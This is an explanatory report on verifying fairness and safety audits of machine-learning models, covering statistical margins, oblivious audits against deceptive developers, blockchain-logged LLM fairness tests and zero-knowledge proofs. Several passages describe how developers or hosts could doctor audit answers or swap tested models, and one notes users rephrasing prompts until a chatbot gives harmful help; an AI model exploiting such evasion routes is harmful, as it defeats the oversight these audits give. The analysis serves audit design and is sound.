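The lender's gap of 0.05 is harder to estimate precisely than a single error rate, because both groups' approval rates are uncertain. The 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.094, a margin of 0.044 either way, assumes the sampling error follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for groups of 1,000 with approval rates near one half. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference gives a guaranteed margin of √(ln 40/1000), or 0.061, so the true gap could be as high as 0.111. If a regulator allowed gaps of up to 0.10, the lender would pass under the bell-curve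 approximation but fail under Hoeffding's inequality.

The published protocols use still more cautious formulas. An early one comes from Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, who proposed that a regulator test a secret model and sign a certificate for it. To certify that the true gap is below ε with confidence 1 − δ (here δ is the chance of error), each group needs at least

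m = 2/(ε − measured gap)² × ln(2 × groups × outcomes/δ)

cases. For the lender there are two groups and two outcomes. Certifying a gap below 0.10 with 95% confidence would take 2/0.05² × ln 160, or about 4,060 people per group, four times as many as it tested.

| Method, at 95% confidence | Margin with 1,000 people per group | People per group for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve approximation | 0.044 | 770 |
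| Hoeffding's inequality on the difference | 0.061 | 1,480 |
| Luck and colleagues | 0.094 | 3,510 |
| Segal and colleagues | 0.101 | 4,060 |

The last two are wide because they bound each group's error separately and then allow for both errors pushing the gap in the same direction. Segal and colleagues also allow for many groups. With 100 groups, the requirement at 95% confidence rises only to about 7,200 people per group, but the total is 720,000. Small groups make this difficult in practice. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample needs about 406,000 people to include 4,060 of its members, unless the auditor seeks them out.

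Segal and colleagues trained models on six datasets of faces, digits, incomes and speech, and tried to certify that error rates differed between groups by less than 0.05. Only two of the datasets produced a model that passed. In one face dataset, the minority group had 559 images and the measured gap was 0.049. They could have certified that model only by raising the limit to around 0.2. A failure of this kind means the auditor has too little evidence, and the model may well be fair.

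Safety tests often look for rare events, which require a different calculation. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a share q of prompts, the chance of seeing none in n fresh prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once q exceeds roughly 3/n. After 1,000 prompts without a harmful answer, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, a service that answers a million similar prompts a day could give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts without a harmful answer.

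### Why an audit set wears out

In the commit, sample, prove procedure, the auditor gives the lender the cases in step 2. The lender can then see which applicants the model got wrong and fix those errors in the next version. That version's score on the same cases will tend to overstate its performance, even if nobody intends to cheat. In Luck and colleagues' experiments, a dishonest developer needed to know only a small part of the audit set to manipulate the audit. The researchers conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public dataset or reuses one that the developer has largely learned. Fresh cases don't fully solve the problem, because a developer who may retry until a model passes gets another chance with each draw.

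How hard it is to collect fresh cases depends on the fairness measure. Demographic parity requires only applicants and their groups, so a busy lender receives new cases every week. The equal opportunity difference also requires knowing who repaid, which can take years.

Segal and colleagues proposed an alternative that keeps the cases hidden even while the model answers them. The lender supplies the model and the regulator supplies the cases to a joint encrypted computation, called secure multiparty computation, in which neither sees the other's input. The regulator learns whether the model passed and receives a hash of the model, which it signs if the model passed. Like the order of the steps, this secrecy prevents the developer from fitting the model to the cases. The regulator can reuse the set, although each verdict still reveals a little about its contents.

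Segal and colleagues also tried to make public test data usable for regulators who can't afford anything else. After the developer finalizes its model, the regulator alters each public case at random. For images, they rotated and cropped them, blanked out some pixels and added noise. On a dataset of faces, the gap in error rates on the altered images was 0.027 for a model trained normally and 0.139 for one trained on skewed samples. Two simple attempts to cheat this test failed.

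The guarantee for public data is much weaker. It assumes that fair and unfair models behave differently on altered cases, which the team supported with experiments but did not prove. They could not determine in advance how large a gap on altered images should count as unfair. It is also unclear how a lender would use the method, because changing an applicant's income may justify a different decision, whereas rotating an image of a face doesn't change whose face it is.

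### Audits that hide which answers count

Many auditors can't demand cryptographic proofs. They send cases to the developer's service and record the decisions it returns, so the developer can doctor them. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated that the minimum number of answers a developer must change to pass is the amount by which the gap between the groups exceeds the limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly between two groups, a developer whose gap is 0.01 over the limit needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

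In their "oblivious" audit, the developer doesn't know which answers the auditor will check:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The developer runs its model on all of them and commits to the full list of answers.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the developer which entries the auditor has read.
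4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers alone.

The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size. Retrieval takes about 28 milliseconds per query for a 128-megabyte list of answers.

To catch doctored answers, the auditor includes "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps because it queried the model earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, assuming the developer wants to hide half of its gap. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the chance of catching a developer hiding a racial gap with 50 canaries was 68% in an ordinary audit and 90% in an oblivious one. On a dataset of hate speech, where the smaller group was 8% of the cases and the gap was tiny, the rates were 1.5% and 2.8%.

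The oblivious audit has a higher detection rate in every comparison, often nearly double, but the size of the gain depends on how cautious the cheat is. The calculation assumes that a developer facing the ordinary audit hides just enough to pass, while one facing the oblivious audit wants at least an 80% chance of passing on a sample it can't see, and so needs a safety margin. In all seven comparisons that margin is larger than the permitted gap, so the calculation assumes the developer erases its gap completely. A developer content with roughly an even chance of passing would change half as many answers, and the canaries would catch it about as often as in an ordinary audit. The team's theorem gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with a chosen probability, but does not show that a cheat needs that many.

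The method prevents a developer from being certain to pass by patching two answers, but the developer can still give good answers on the whole candidate set, which both sides know. If the developer sees that set before finishing the model, Luck and colleagues' warning about ordinary audit sets applies to the candidates too. Committing to the model before seeing the set would help, but the auditor would also need proof that the answers came from the committed model, which private information retrieval doesn't provide.

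### When the population is the wrong one

All these guarantees apply only to the population D from which the auditor draws cases. Suppose the lender's true gap is 0.05 among its current applicants, and next year the lender expands into a region where the same model has a gap of 0.20. If the new region supplies 30% of applicants in each group, the overall gap becomes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095. The certificate is still correct for the old population, and drawing more cases from that population would not have revealed the larger gap.

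Checking live decisions would reveal it, which is why Luck and colleagues list continuous auditing as one option. By then, though, the model would already have refused people, so continuous auditing can supplement a test before release but not replace it.

The cases can also be unrepresentative from the start. A lender's files cover only people who chose to apply, and a better reputation for fairness or a new advertising campaign would bring in others. Godinot and colleagues warn that if the candidate set doesn't reflect the situations in which the model operates, a model that passes the audit may not be fair on cases outside that set.

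The problem is worse for safety tests, because some users look for prompts that produce harmful answers. An evaluator may draw 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary conversations, see no harmful answers and correctly conclude that fewer than 0.3% of such prompts produce one. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack rephrases the request until something works and shares the wording with others, so a prompt that is one in a million among those the evaluator samples from may be the only one they use.

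## Experiments with fairness evaluations recorded on a blockchain

A transparency log does not stop someone from recording an invented score. A blockchain can in principle protect better against this, because it can run the test program itself, so no analyst handles the score before it is recorded. *A Transparent Fairness Evaluation Protocol for Open-Source Language Model Benchmarking* (Massaroli, Iara and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach on three families of open-source language models (Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral). The short workshop paper gives enough figures for readers to recalculate the main results.

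### A test run by a smart contract

The smart contract runs on the Internet Computer, a public blockchain whose contracts can store data and send requests to ordinary web services. It holds the test datasets, a library of prompt templates, the code that sends requests and the code that computes the scores. An evaluation has four steps:

1. The contract fills in a template with a case from a stored dataset.
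2. It sends the prompt over the web to a company that runs the model.
3. It checks whether the reply has the required format, such as a single letter.
4. It stores the prompt and the reply, and computes the scores.

The model runs entirely outside the blockchain. Massaroli and colleagues write that the contract queries Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that the tested models ran on Novita.ai, a commercial host.

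Anyone can read the stored prompts and replies, recompute the scores, or apply a different fairness measure to the same replies. This offers more than a signed results file because the score has to follow from replies that everyone can see.

### Predicting reading scores

One test uses data from PISA, an international survey of student performance. Each of 500 prompts describes a student with about twenty attributes, including race, the parents' education and the size of the school. The model must answer H if it predicts a reading score of 500 or more, and L otherwise.

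| | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | −0.019 | −0.004 | 0.123 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.012 | 0.077 | 0.056 |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 59.8% | 50.7% |
| Answers that change with the student's gender | 32.6% | 35.3% | 55.5% |

Massaroli and colleagues conclude that Llama is the fairest of the three on this test, except on the parity difference, where DeepSeek is closer to zero. They give no error margins. If the 500 prompts split evenly between two groups and the model answers H about half the time, the 95% margin on a parity difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/250 + 0.25/250), or about 0.09. The gaps for Llama and DeepSeek are far smaller than that, so their order could be due to chance, and only Mistral's gap stands out.

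Even Mistral's gap is doubtful, because the scores seem to rest on fewer than 500 answers. Llama's accuracy of 0.5308 would require 265.4 correct answers out of 500. Its published figures do fit a set of 130 answers, in which 79 students were high scorers and Llama answered H 60 times, correctly in 39 cases, and L 70 times, correctly in 30:

- Precision, the share of H answers that are right: 39/60 = 0.6500
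- Recall, the share of high scorers who got an H: 39/79 = 0.4937
- Accuracy: (39 + 30)/130 = 0.5308

All three match the paper to four decimals. The same method gives 82 answers for DeepSeek and 227 for Mistral. Larger sets with the same proportions would also fit (260 or 390 for Llama), but 500 would not. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out replies in the wrong format. With 227 answers, Mistral's margin is about 0.13, so its gap of 0.123 could be due to chance.

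The recovered counts also cast doubt on the test's validity. Answering H for every student would have been right in 61% of Llama's cases, 63% of DeepSeek's and 56% of Mistral's, and each figure is higher than that model's own accuracy. A model that can't do the task will often look fair on this measure, because guessing treats both groups alike.

The last row of the table has a similar weakness. A model that picked between two answers at random would change its answer half the time, whether or not the student's gender changed. Massaroli and colleagues don't report how often answers change when the prompt stays the same, so Mistral's 55.5% might reflect bias or randomness.

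### Stereotypes

The largest test has 4,229 prompts from StereoSet, a public collection of sentences about professions, gender, religion and race. The model either fills in a blank or picks the next sentence. One option fits a stereotype, another contradicts it, and a third is nonsense.

Two numbers summarise the replies. The language score L is the percentage that make sense, and the stereotype score S is the percentage of those that follow the stereotype, so 50 is neutral. An index combines them:

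Index = L × min(S, 100 − S)/50

A model scores 100 if it always makes sense and chooses the stereotype exactly half the time. The formula reproduces the three published totals to within 0.01.

| | Llama | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language score L | 81.05 | 34.51 | 19.17 |
| Stereotype score S | 60.64 | 62.85 | 55.79 |
| Published index | 63.81 | 25.64 | 16.95 |
| Index if L were 81.05 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 71.7 |

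Massaroli and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek and Mistral show more pronounced biases than Llama, but Mistral's stereotype score is the closest of the three to neutral. Its index is low because it seldom gave a usable answer. A language score of 19.17 caps the index at 19.17, even for a perfectly neutral model. Llama would have matched Mistral's index of 16.95 even if it had chosen the stereotype about 90% of the time.

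Mistral's language score of 19 is suspiciously low. Picking one of the three options at random would give a sensible answer two times out of three, so Mistral probably failed on format far more than on language. Its index was 32.65 for choosing the next sentence and 1.14 for filling in blanks. If the two tasks had about the same number of prompts, Mistral gave sensible answers to at most 6% of the blanks. This also weakens the case for Mistral, because its stereotype score then comes from roughly 800 replies, mostly to one kind of question, whereas Llama's comes from about 3,400 replies to both kinds.

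### Three languages

The third dataset, Kaleidoscope, consists of 814 multiple-choice exam questions in English, 741 in Spanish and 1,000 in Portuguese. Models had to reply with only JSON, a standard format for structured data.

DeepSeek broke that rule in 90.1% of its Portuguese replies, often by adding text outside the required structure. Its overall accuracy was therefore 5.9% in Portuguese, compared with 46.7% in English. But 59.5% of its about 99 valid Portuguese replies were correct, the highest share for any model in any language. Llama's format errors rose from 5.2% in English to 44.7% in Portuguese, and Mistral's from 20.4% to 74.5%.

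Massaroli and colleagues report that accuracy is highest in English, followed by Spanish and then Portuguese. When only replies in the right format are counted, all three models did best in Portuguese. This doesn't show the models are better at Portuguese, because the few Portuguese questions they answered in the right format may have been easier. Formatting failures would matter to a customer whose software needs JSON, but a student chatting with the model would hardly notice them.

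A more serious problem with the comparison is that the questions differ between languages. The paper describes the prompts as parallel, but its English example is about spiders' webs, its Spanish one about antipsychotic drugs and its Portuguese one about Descartes. A gap between languages could therefore be due only to the different questions.

The blockchain did not affect any of these difficulties. It can preserve all 901 badly formatted replies for anyone who wants to rescore them, but it also preserves whatever rule the contract applied to them.

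### Which model answered

Massaroli and colleagues write that their method ensures a "verifiable linkage" between results and specific model versions. The contract can't establish that link, because it sends a model's name to the host and receives only text. Hosts sometimes serve altered models. If a host runs a compressed copy to save money, or an older version, the contract still records the reply under the requested name.

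This is a case of what blockchain engineers call the oracle problem. A contract can only read data on its own chain, so outside data has to come through some channel, traditionally a third-party service called an oracle. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in August, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain that an oracle can confirm which website supplied a piece of data but not that the data is correct. They apply the same reasoning to AI. A blockchain entry stating that model X gave answer Z to question Y doesn't prove that anyone ran X, and proving it would take secure hardware or computationally intensive cryptography. The survey isn't hostile to oracles, since one of its two editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a company that builds them.

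The blockchain's developers have a partial solution. On the Internet Computer, the computers that run a contract fetch the outside data themselves and agree on it. Internet Computer's *HTTPS Outcalls* presents this feature as removing the middleman, since no relay can alter a reply on its way to the contract. The host that sends the reply could still falsify it, and the Internet Computer documentation lists the honesty of the outside service among its assumptions.

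Open models allow a better check, because a reader can download the weights, verify their hash, rerun the stored prompts and compare the answers.

### When 13 computers get 13 answers

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes it hard for the computers on a blockchain, called nodes, to agree on a reply. In the Internet Computer's default mode, typically 13 nodes send the same request within milliseconds of one another, and a result counts only if a supermajority of them received it, according to the Internet Computer documentation. A contract can supply a "transform" function that removes irrelevant differences, such as the time of the reply. Without one, the nodes will probably fail to agree, according to the Internet Computer guide.

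For the PISA test, a transform could reduce each reply to H or L. The nodes would agree more often, but this would also change what the test measures. Suppose a model answers H for a certain student 70% of the time, and agreement requires nine of 13 nodes. The nodes would agree on H about 65% of the time and on L about 0.4% of the time, and would fail to agree the remaining third of the time. H would make up more than 99% of the recorded answers, although a user would see it only 70% of the time.

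The distortion would be worse for safety tests. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, the chance that nine of 13 nodes all receive a harmful answer is less than one in a trillion. A contract that recorded only whether the agreed answer was harmful would almost never record a harmful one.

There are several ways around this, each with a cost:

- The host can return a saved copy of its first reply when it recognises a repeated request. A reply to a question in *HTTP outcalls to LLMs*, a thread on the Internet Computer's developer forum, suggests an "idempotency key", an identifier that makes this possible. The nodes then confirm that the host sent them all the same text, which is weaker than 13 separate answers.
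- A single node can send the request. This avoids disagreement, but that node could alter the reply.
- The nodes can pass their separate replies to the contract without reconciling them. This suits a fairness or safety test best, because the contract can count how often each answer occurs.
- The nodes can accept answers that mean the same thing. GenLayer's *Intelligent Contracts* describes a blockchain that does this by having a language model compare them, which adds a second model whose judgement the reader has to trust.

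Massaroli and colleagues don't report which mode they used or how random they allowed the answers to be. The choice of mode also affects whether a host could cheat. Their three datasets contain 7,284 prompts, so testing three models in the default mode would generate at least 284,000 requests, arriving in bursts of 13. A host could easily recognise the test and treat it differently from ordinary traffic.

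### A public board of encrypted results

Evaluators can put every prompt and reply on a public blockchain when the tests use exam questions and stereotypes, but a lender can't publish its applicants' repayment histories this way. *Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023) presents Fairness as a Service, a system for private data that uses a public board of encrypted entries instead of a blockchain.

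Take the lender's 2,000 applicants. Three yes-or-no facts matter for the usual fairness measures: the applicant's group, whether they repaid, and whether the model approved them. These make eight possible types. For applicant i, the lender posts

Cᵢ = g^(xᵢyᵢ) × g^(pᵢ)

Here g is a public number, and pᵢ is one of eight fixed numbers that stand for the types. The first factor is a mask that hides the type. The lender chooses xᵢ at random and derives the mask from that and the values published for all the other applicants, in such a way that the exponents xᵢyᵢ add up to zero. When anyone multiplies all the entries together, the masks cancel:

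C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ = g^(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The eight numbers are 1, 2^m, 2^(2m) and so on up to 2^(7m), where 2^m is larger than the number of applicants (m is 11 here). This spacing gives each type its own block of binary digits in the total, so the total determines how many applicants are of each type. The lender announces the eight counts, and anyone can check them against the product. Each entry has a zero-knowledge proof attached, which shows that the entry is one of the eight types without revealing which.

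Toreini and colleagues' printed formulas for calculating fairness measures from counts mistakenly divide each group's approvals by the total number of cases instead of by the size of the group. If a model approved 750 of 1,500 people in group A and 250 of 500 in group B, the approval rates would be equal, but the printed formula would give a ratio of three to one. Since the counts are public, any reader can redo the division correctly, which is a good argument for publishing them.

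The team tested the system on a laptop with 3,166 cases from a US survey of medical spending, checking whether a simple model recommended extra care equally across racial groups. The test took around 15 hours, or about 17 seconds per case. Preparing encrypted tables, which a developer can do before the model exists, took almost 13 of those hours, and checking proofs took most of the rest. Companies could tolerate this run time for an occasional audit of a few thousand decisions. A cautious audit of 100 groups might need to check 720,000 people, which would take about five months on the same laptop.

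The more serious limitation is that the lender encrypts its own results. The proofs show that every entry is one of the eight types, but a lender that invented all 2,000 entries would pass every check. Toreini and colleagues state that they assume honest reporting and suggest letting an outsider supply the test data and the true outcomes.

Their journal version, *Fairness as a Service (FaaS)* (2023), gives the job to volunteer auditors, who query the model as ordinary customers would, encrypt the responses and post them to the board. The developer can't tailor its answers if it can't tell auditors from customers. The design now relies on volunteers to be honest and on the organisation that runs the board to make sure each person audits only once. Toreini and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee before deployment, since volunteers can only query a service that is already open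 to them.

Fairness as a Service protects the data much better than the smart contract does, but it gives readers less to inspect. Neither can show which model produced the answers. A witnessed log would be enough to host the bulletin board.

### Leaderboards on a ledger

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, address a different weakness of public rankings: a company can test many versions of a model in private and submit only the one that scores best. Their proposed leaderboard has four stages:

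1. The sponsor of a test commits to a hidden set of questions and puts down a deposit, which it loses if the test is poor.
2. Developers register hashes of their models, also with a deposit. They can't change a model afterwards, and withdrawing it invalidates its score.
3. Several independent computers run each model on the questions and compare their outputs.
4. Auditors grade the outputs without being told which model produced them, and the scores go permanently on the ledger.

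In theory, this improves on Massaroli and colleagues' system in two ways. First, developers finalize their models before the questions are released, as a sound audit requires. Second, if the computers that run an open model check its hash, the check confirms which weights they are running. But a company with a secret model would have to give its weights to strangers or persuade them to use secure hardware.

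It only partly solves the problem of selective submission. A company can still test twenty versions on similar questions of its own and register the best. But it can no longer pick the version that got lucky on the official questions, or quietly drop a bad score afterwards.

The payment scheme can also penalise auditors who are right. An auditor earns a reward for a vote that matches the consensus and risks a fine for one that doesn't. In the paper's worked example, the reward is 6 and the fine is 8, and an honest auditor who errs 30% of the time still expects to earn at least 3 per vote. The calculation treats auditors' errors as independent. If most auditors miss the same problem, such as a slur in a dialect they don't speak, an auditor who spots it votes against the consensus and risks a fine. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be correlated and recommend drawing automated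 graders from different model families.

They have not tested the leaderboard. Their experiments cover another part of the framework, in which auditors check a model's reasoning step by step.

### Transparency and bias

Proposals without experiments are common in this field. Naserameri and Rilling (2026), in *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution*, reviewed 49 studies on using blockchains to make AI or software more trustworthy, and judged that the area is still maturing. They classified 19 of the studies as empirical, though a second count in the review, also of 49 studies, lists only 14. They found that 34 studies named no specific tool. Security was by far the most common concern. Four studies dealt with fairness and one with oracles, which bring outside data onto a blockchain, although every scheme that tests an outside model needs such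 data. The review's searches date from May 2025, so it may miss recent work.

Allen and colleagues list the idea that blockchains can solve AI bias as a misconception in their field. Models pick up bias from their training data and methods, and recording evaluation results on a blockchain doesn't change either. They do think blockchains can encourage transparency, for instance by letting developers commit publicly to their training data or safeguards, but they want case studies showing that this transparency affects what developers and users do.

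Advocates reply that transparency works through incentives. FAI3, the Buenos Aires group to which Massaroli belongs, argued in an earlier hackathon project that a public leaderboard of fairness scores would push companies to reduce bias. In that version, users submitted their own model's predictions for the contract to score, so anyone could have submitted predictions that made their model look fairer than it was. Having the contract collect the answers itself was a clear improvement, which suggests that such systems can get better with use.

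However, a blockchain doesn't determine which results researchers publish. Massaroli and colleagues announced tests on the COMPAS reoffending data in their workshop abstract, but their full paper contains none. There may be an innocent reason, such as a change of plan, but the ledger's permanence doesn't help readers of the paper find it.

The incentive argument also assumes that a higher score means less bias. A developer trying to raise Mistral's 16.95 on the stereotype index could train the model to follow the answer format. If that raised its language score to Llama's level without changing its stereotype score, the index would rise to about 72 and Mistral would move from last place to first, even though it would choose stereotypes as often as before.

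## Experiments with proofs that keep the model secret

With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can prove that its approval rates of 52% and 47% came from the model weights it committed to, without revealing those weights. A regulator can check the proof in seconds. A smart contract that queries a model over the web can't verify which weights produced the results.

### Turning a model into equations

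Proof systems work on equations between whole numbers, so the developer first has to rewrite the model as a list of them. Suppose the lender's model multiplies an applicant's income x₁ and debt x₂ by secret weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and approves anyone who scores at least 5. An approval then needs a solution to these equations:

a = w₁ × x₁

b = w₂ × x₂

s = a + b

d = s − 5, where d is one of 0, 1, 2, … 65,535

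c = Hash(w₁, w₂, r)

For an applicant with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, weights of 5 and −4 give a = 15, b = −8, s = 7 and d = 2, so every condition holds. If the score s had been 4, d would be −1, which isn't on the permitted list, and the lender couldn't prove an approval. Many pairs of weights would satisfy the first four equations, but the fifth forces the lender to use the pair it committed to in the published value c, where r is the random number it chose when committing.

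A neural network requires far more equations of the same kinds. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a check for maximums that covers this step. If the step turns a into m, the check requires that m × (m − a) = 0 and that neither m nor m − a is negative. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that the input and output appear together in a public table.

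The prover encodes the equations and their solution as polynomials and commits to them, because checking millions of equations one at a time would be slow and would expose the weights. A certain combination of the polynomials is zero everywhere if every equation holds, but zero at no more than n points, where n is its degree, if even one fails. The reader therefore only has to test one random point. With n at 16 million and about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false solution would pass with a probability of roughly 1 in 2²³⁰. The prover also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the weights.

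### A general system and its costs

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to evaluation results for many kinds of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the prover.) Their procedure has five steps:

1. The developer converts the model to a standard file format, and a program called ezkl turns it into equations.
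2. The program generates a large proving key, which the developer uses, and a small verification key, which the developer publishes.
3. The developer runs the model on the audit set as usual, then makes a proof for each answer. Every proof includes a hash of the weights.
4. The developer combines the proofs into one record.
5. After release, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

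Some of the team work for the company that develops ezkl, but they call the system "extremely slow". The last column below shows their time for one proof multiplied by the lender's 2,000 applicants.

| Model | Parameters | Time per proof | Proving key | 2,000 proofs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 0.7 MB | 3 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 30 | 0.3 s | 16 MB | 10 minutes |
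| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 276 MB | 1.6 hours |
| Small neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 10 minutes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 1.7 hours |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 19 hours |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB | 3.3 days |
| nanoGPT (a tiny language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 64 days |

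Checking a proof took between 0.01 and 2.7 seconds. The time to make one depends more on the number of equations than on the number of parameters. The language model has a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but needs 9.4 million equations instead of 2 million. The system also rounds this number up to the next power of two, so a proof for the language model takes as long to make as one with 16.8 million equations.

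Memory was the tighter limit, because the machine has to hold the whole proving key. *NanoZK* (2026) avoids this by proving a model layer by layer. In its tests on a machine with 64 GB of memory, ezkl's single proof grew to more than 14 MB before ezkl ran out of memory, while each of NanoZK's layer proofs stayed at about 3.6 KB. The times NanoZK reports for a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, are projections.

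The proofs of South and colleagues also depend on public parameters computed from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge a proof. Many people contributed to the number in a public ceremony, so it stays secret if at least one of them deleted their share. But the parameters encode the number on an elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right that curves of about 256 bits are broken, an attacker may be able to recover the number even if every contributor deleted their share. A proof logged before an attacker could do this would still count, as with old signatures.

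### What the lender reveals with its results

South and colleagues describe three ways to package the proofs:

- A simple bundle contains every proof with the model's answer. It costs almost nothing extra, and readers can calculate any measure they like from the answers. A regulator that knew the applicants' ages could find the 0.15 gap between older and younger people that the lender left out. A rival could also use the answers to train a copy of the model.
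- A single combined proof shows that all the individual proofs are valid. It still reveals every answer and takes more computing, so it mainly makes sense on a blockchain, where space is expensive.
- A custom proof also does the scoring inside the equations and reveals only the final figure. This protects the developer best, but it costs the most, and someone has to check the scoring code.

A lender with something to hide would choose the custom proof. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where good overall accuracy can conceal much worse results for some groups. A regulator could reasonably insist on the bundle, or at least on scores for every group it cares about.

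None of the three experiments keeps the test secret from the developer, because whoever makes the proof needs both the model's weights and the test prompts. An evaluator with 1,000 hidden safety prompts would have to give them to the developer and write new ones for the next model.

The record shows only that a model with the stated score exists, so South and colleagues added the challenge. They worry that a developer could tune a model for safety, report the results, and then serve an untuned version because it performs better. The developer can answer users immediately and generate the proofs later, so challenges don't slow the service down.

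However, a successful response shows only that the tested model can produce the answer, which a different model may have actually produced. Suppose the lender secretly uses a retrained model that agrees with the tested one on 95% of applicants. Each random challenge then has a 5% chance of exposing the switch, so users would need about 60 challenges for a 95% chance of exposing it. South and colleagues suggest paying users whose challenges succeed. In this example, the payment would have to be 20 times the cost of a challenge for users to break even on average.

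### Fairness to one applicant and to groups

Demographic parity tells a refused applicant little about their own case. Individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike, is closer to what they want to know. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use a local version of it. A model f is ε-fair to applicant x* if

f(x) = f(x*) for every x with distance(x, x*) ≤ ε

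The distance ignores protected characteristics such as sex. With ε = 0.3, the decision would stay the same for someone of the other sex whose remaining details differ by a total distance of up to 0.3 standard deviations.

Each customer gets a decision, a value of ε and a proof of both. This type of network divides all possible applicants into regions and applies a linear formula within each. The method starts in the applicant's region and searches outward for the nearest point where the decision would flip. It repeats the search for each value of the protected characteristic and reports a conservative estimate of the smallest distance, because proving the exact figure would take too much computation.

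On a German credit dataset this took about 1.17 minutes per customer, or 39 hours for 2,000. The networks had at most ten hidden neurons, and the number of regions can grow exponentially as neurons are added. The evidence that ε tracks fairness is also weak. Yadav and colleagues compared "fair" and "unfair" models, but they based those labels on how strongly they had restrained each model from overfitting, relying on earlier research. A model that refuses everybody would get a perfect certificate, and so might one that discriminates by postcode, since two people in different postcodes don't count as similar.

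Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, certify fairness between groups and keep checking after release. The lender first proves that its committed model's gap is below a limit on a dataset of the lender's choosing. Then, for each real applicant, the lender signs the decision and the applicant sends a hash of the query and decision to an auditor. This adds about a quarter of a second. Later the lender proves what the gap was across all these decisions, and the auditor picks ν of them at random from each group for a full check against the committed model. If the lender has cheated by enough to shift the gap by ε (here a difference between gaps, not a distance),

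Pr[caught] ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a lender that hides a gap of 0.01 has about a 5 in a billion chance of going undetected. At one point the paper gives the same probability for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.7%, which would still deter most lenders.

The final audit of a simple credit model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per customer, averaged over all customers, including the many whose decisions nobody checks. At that rate, the whole audit would take about 115 days.

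OATH is much more practical for a busy lender than a separate fairness certificate for each customer, but it requires more trust. It assumes that the lender, auditor and customers don't collude, and that the lender can't invent customers with favourable decisions to reduce the measured gap. Only the auditor who took part can verify the proof, so a court would have to take the auditor's word for it, whereas anyone can check a FairProof certificate.

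### Certifying fairness before release

OATH's second check needs real customers, some of whom an unfair model will already have refused. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, try to avoid both customers and test cases by calculating a limit on unfairness from the weights themselves. They need only two summary figures for each input, such as income: δ, the difference between the groups' averages, and Δ, the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. For logistic regression, a standard credit model, the limit is

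Gap ≤ ¼ × |sum of w × δ| + ½ × (sum of |w| × Δ)

If a model has one input with a weight of 1, the groups' averages differ by 0.2, and the furthest person is 3 from their group's average, the limit on the gap is 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55. A gap can never exceed 1, so this limit gives a regulator no information.

The published results have the same problem. All 18 models that Zhang and colleagues tested have limits above 1. One neural network had a true gap of 0.138 and a limit of 98.37. They acknowledge the problem and propose using the limit as a score for comparing models with the same structure. The score ranked the three models in each group correctly, but by very uneven amounts. In one case, cutting the true gap from 0.095 to 0.007 lowered the score only from 56.99 to 54.79.

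A lender could also game the score. The formula limits the gap in average predicted probabilities, but the lender makes decisions by applying a cut-off to those probabilities. If the lender divides every weight by 1,000, the score falls a thousandfold. The approvals stay the same, because everyone who was above a 50% cut-off is still above it, though only slightly.

FairZK proved the score of a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop. It relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. But the team's own comparison weakens the case for a score based on weights. With the same software, proving a small network's actual answers for all 45,222 people in an income dataset took 40 seconds, which is fast enough for a lender to prove the real fairness gap instead.

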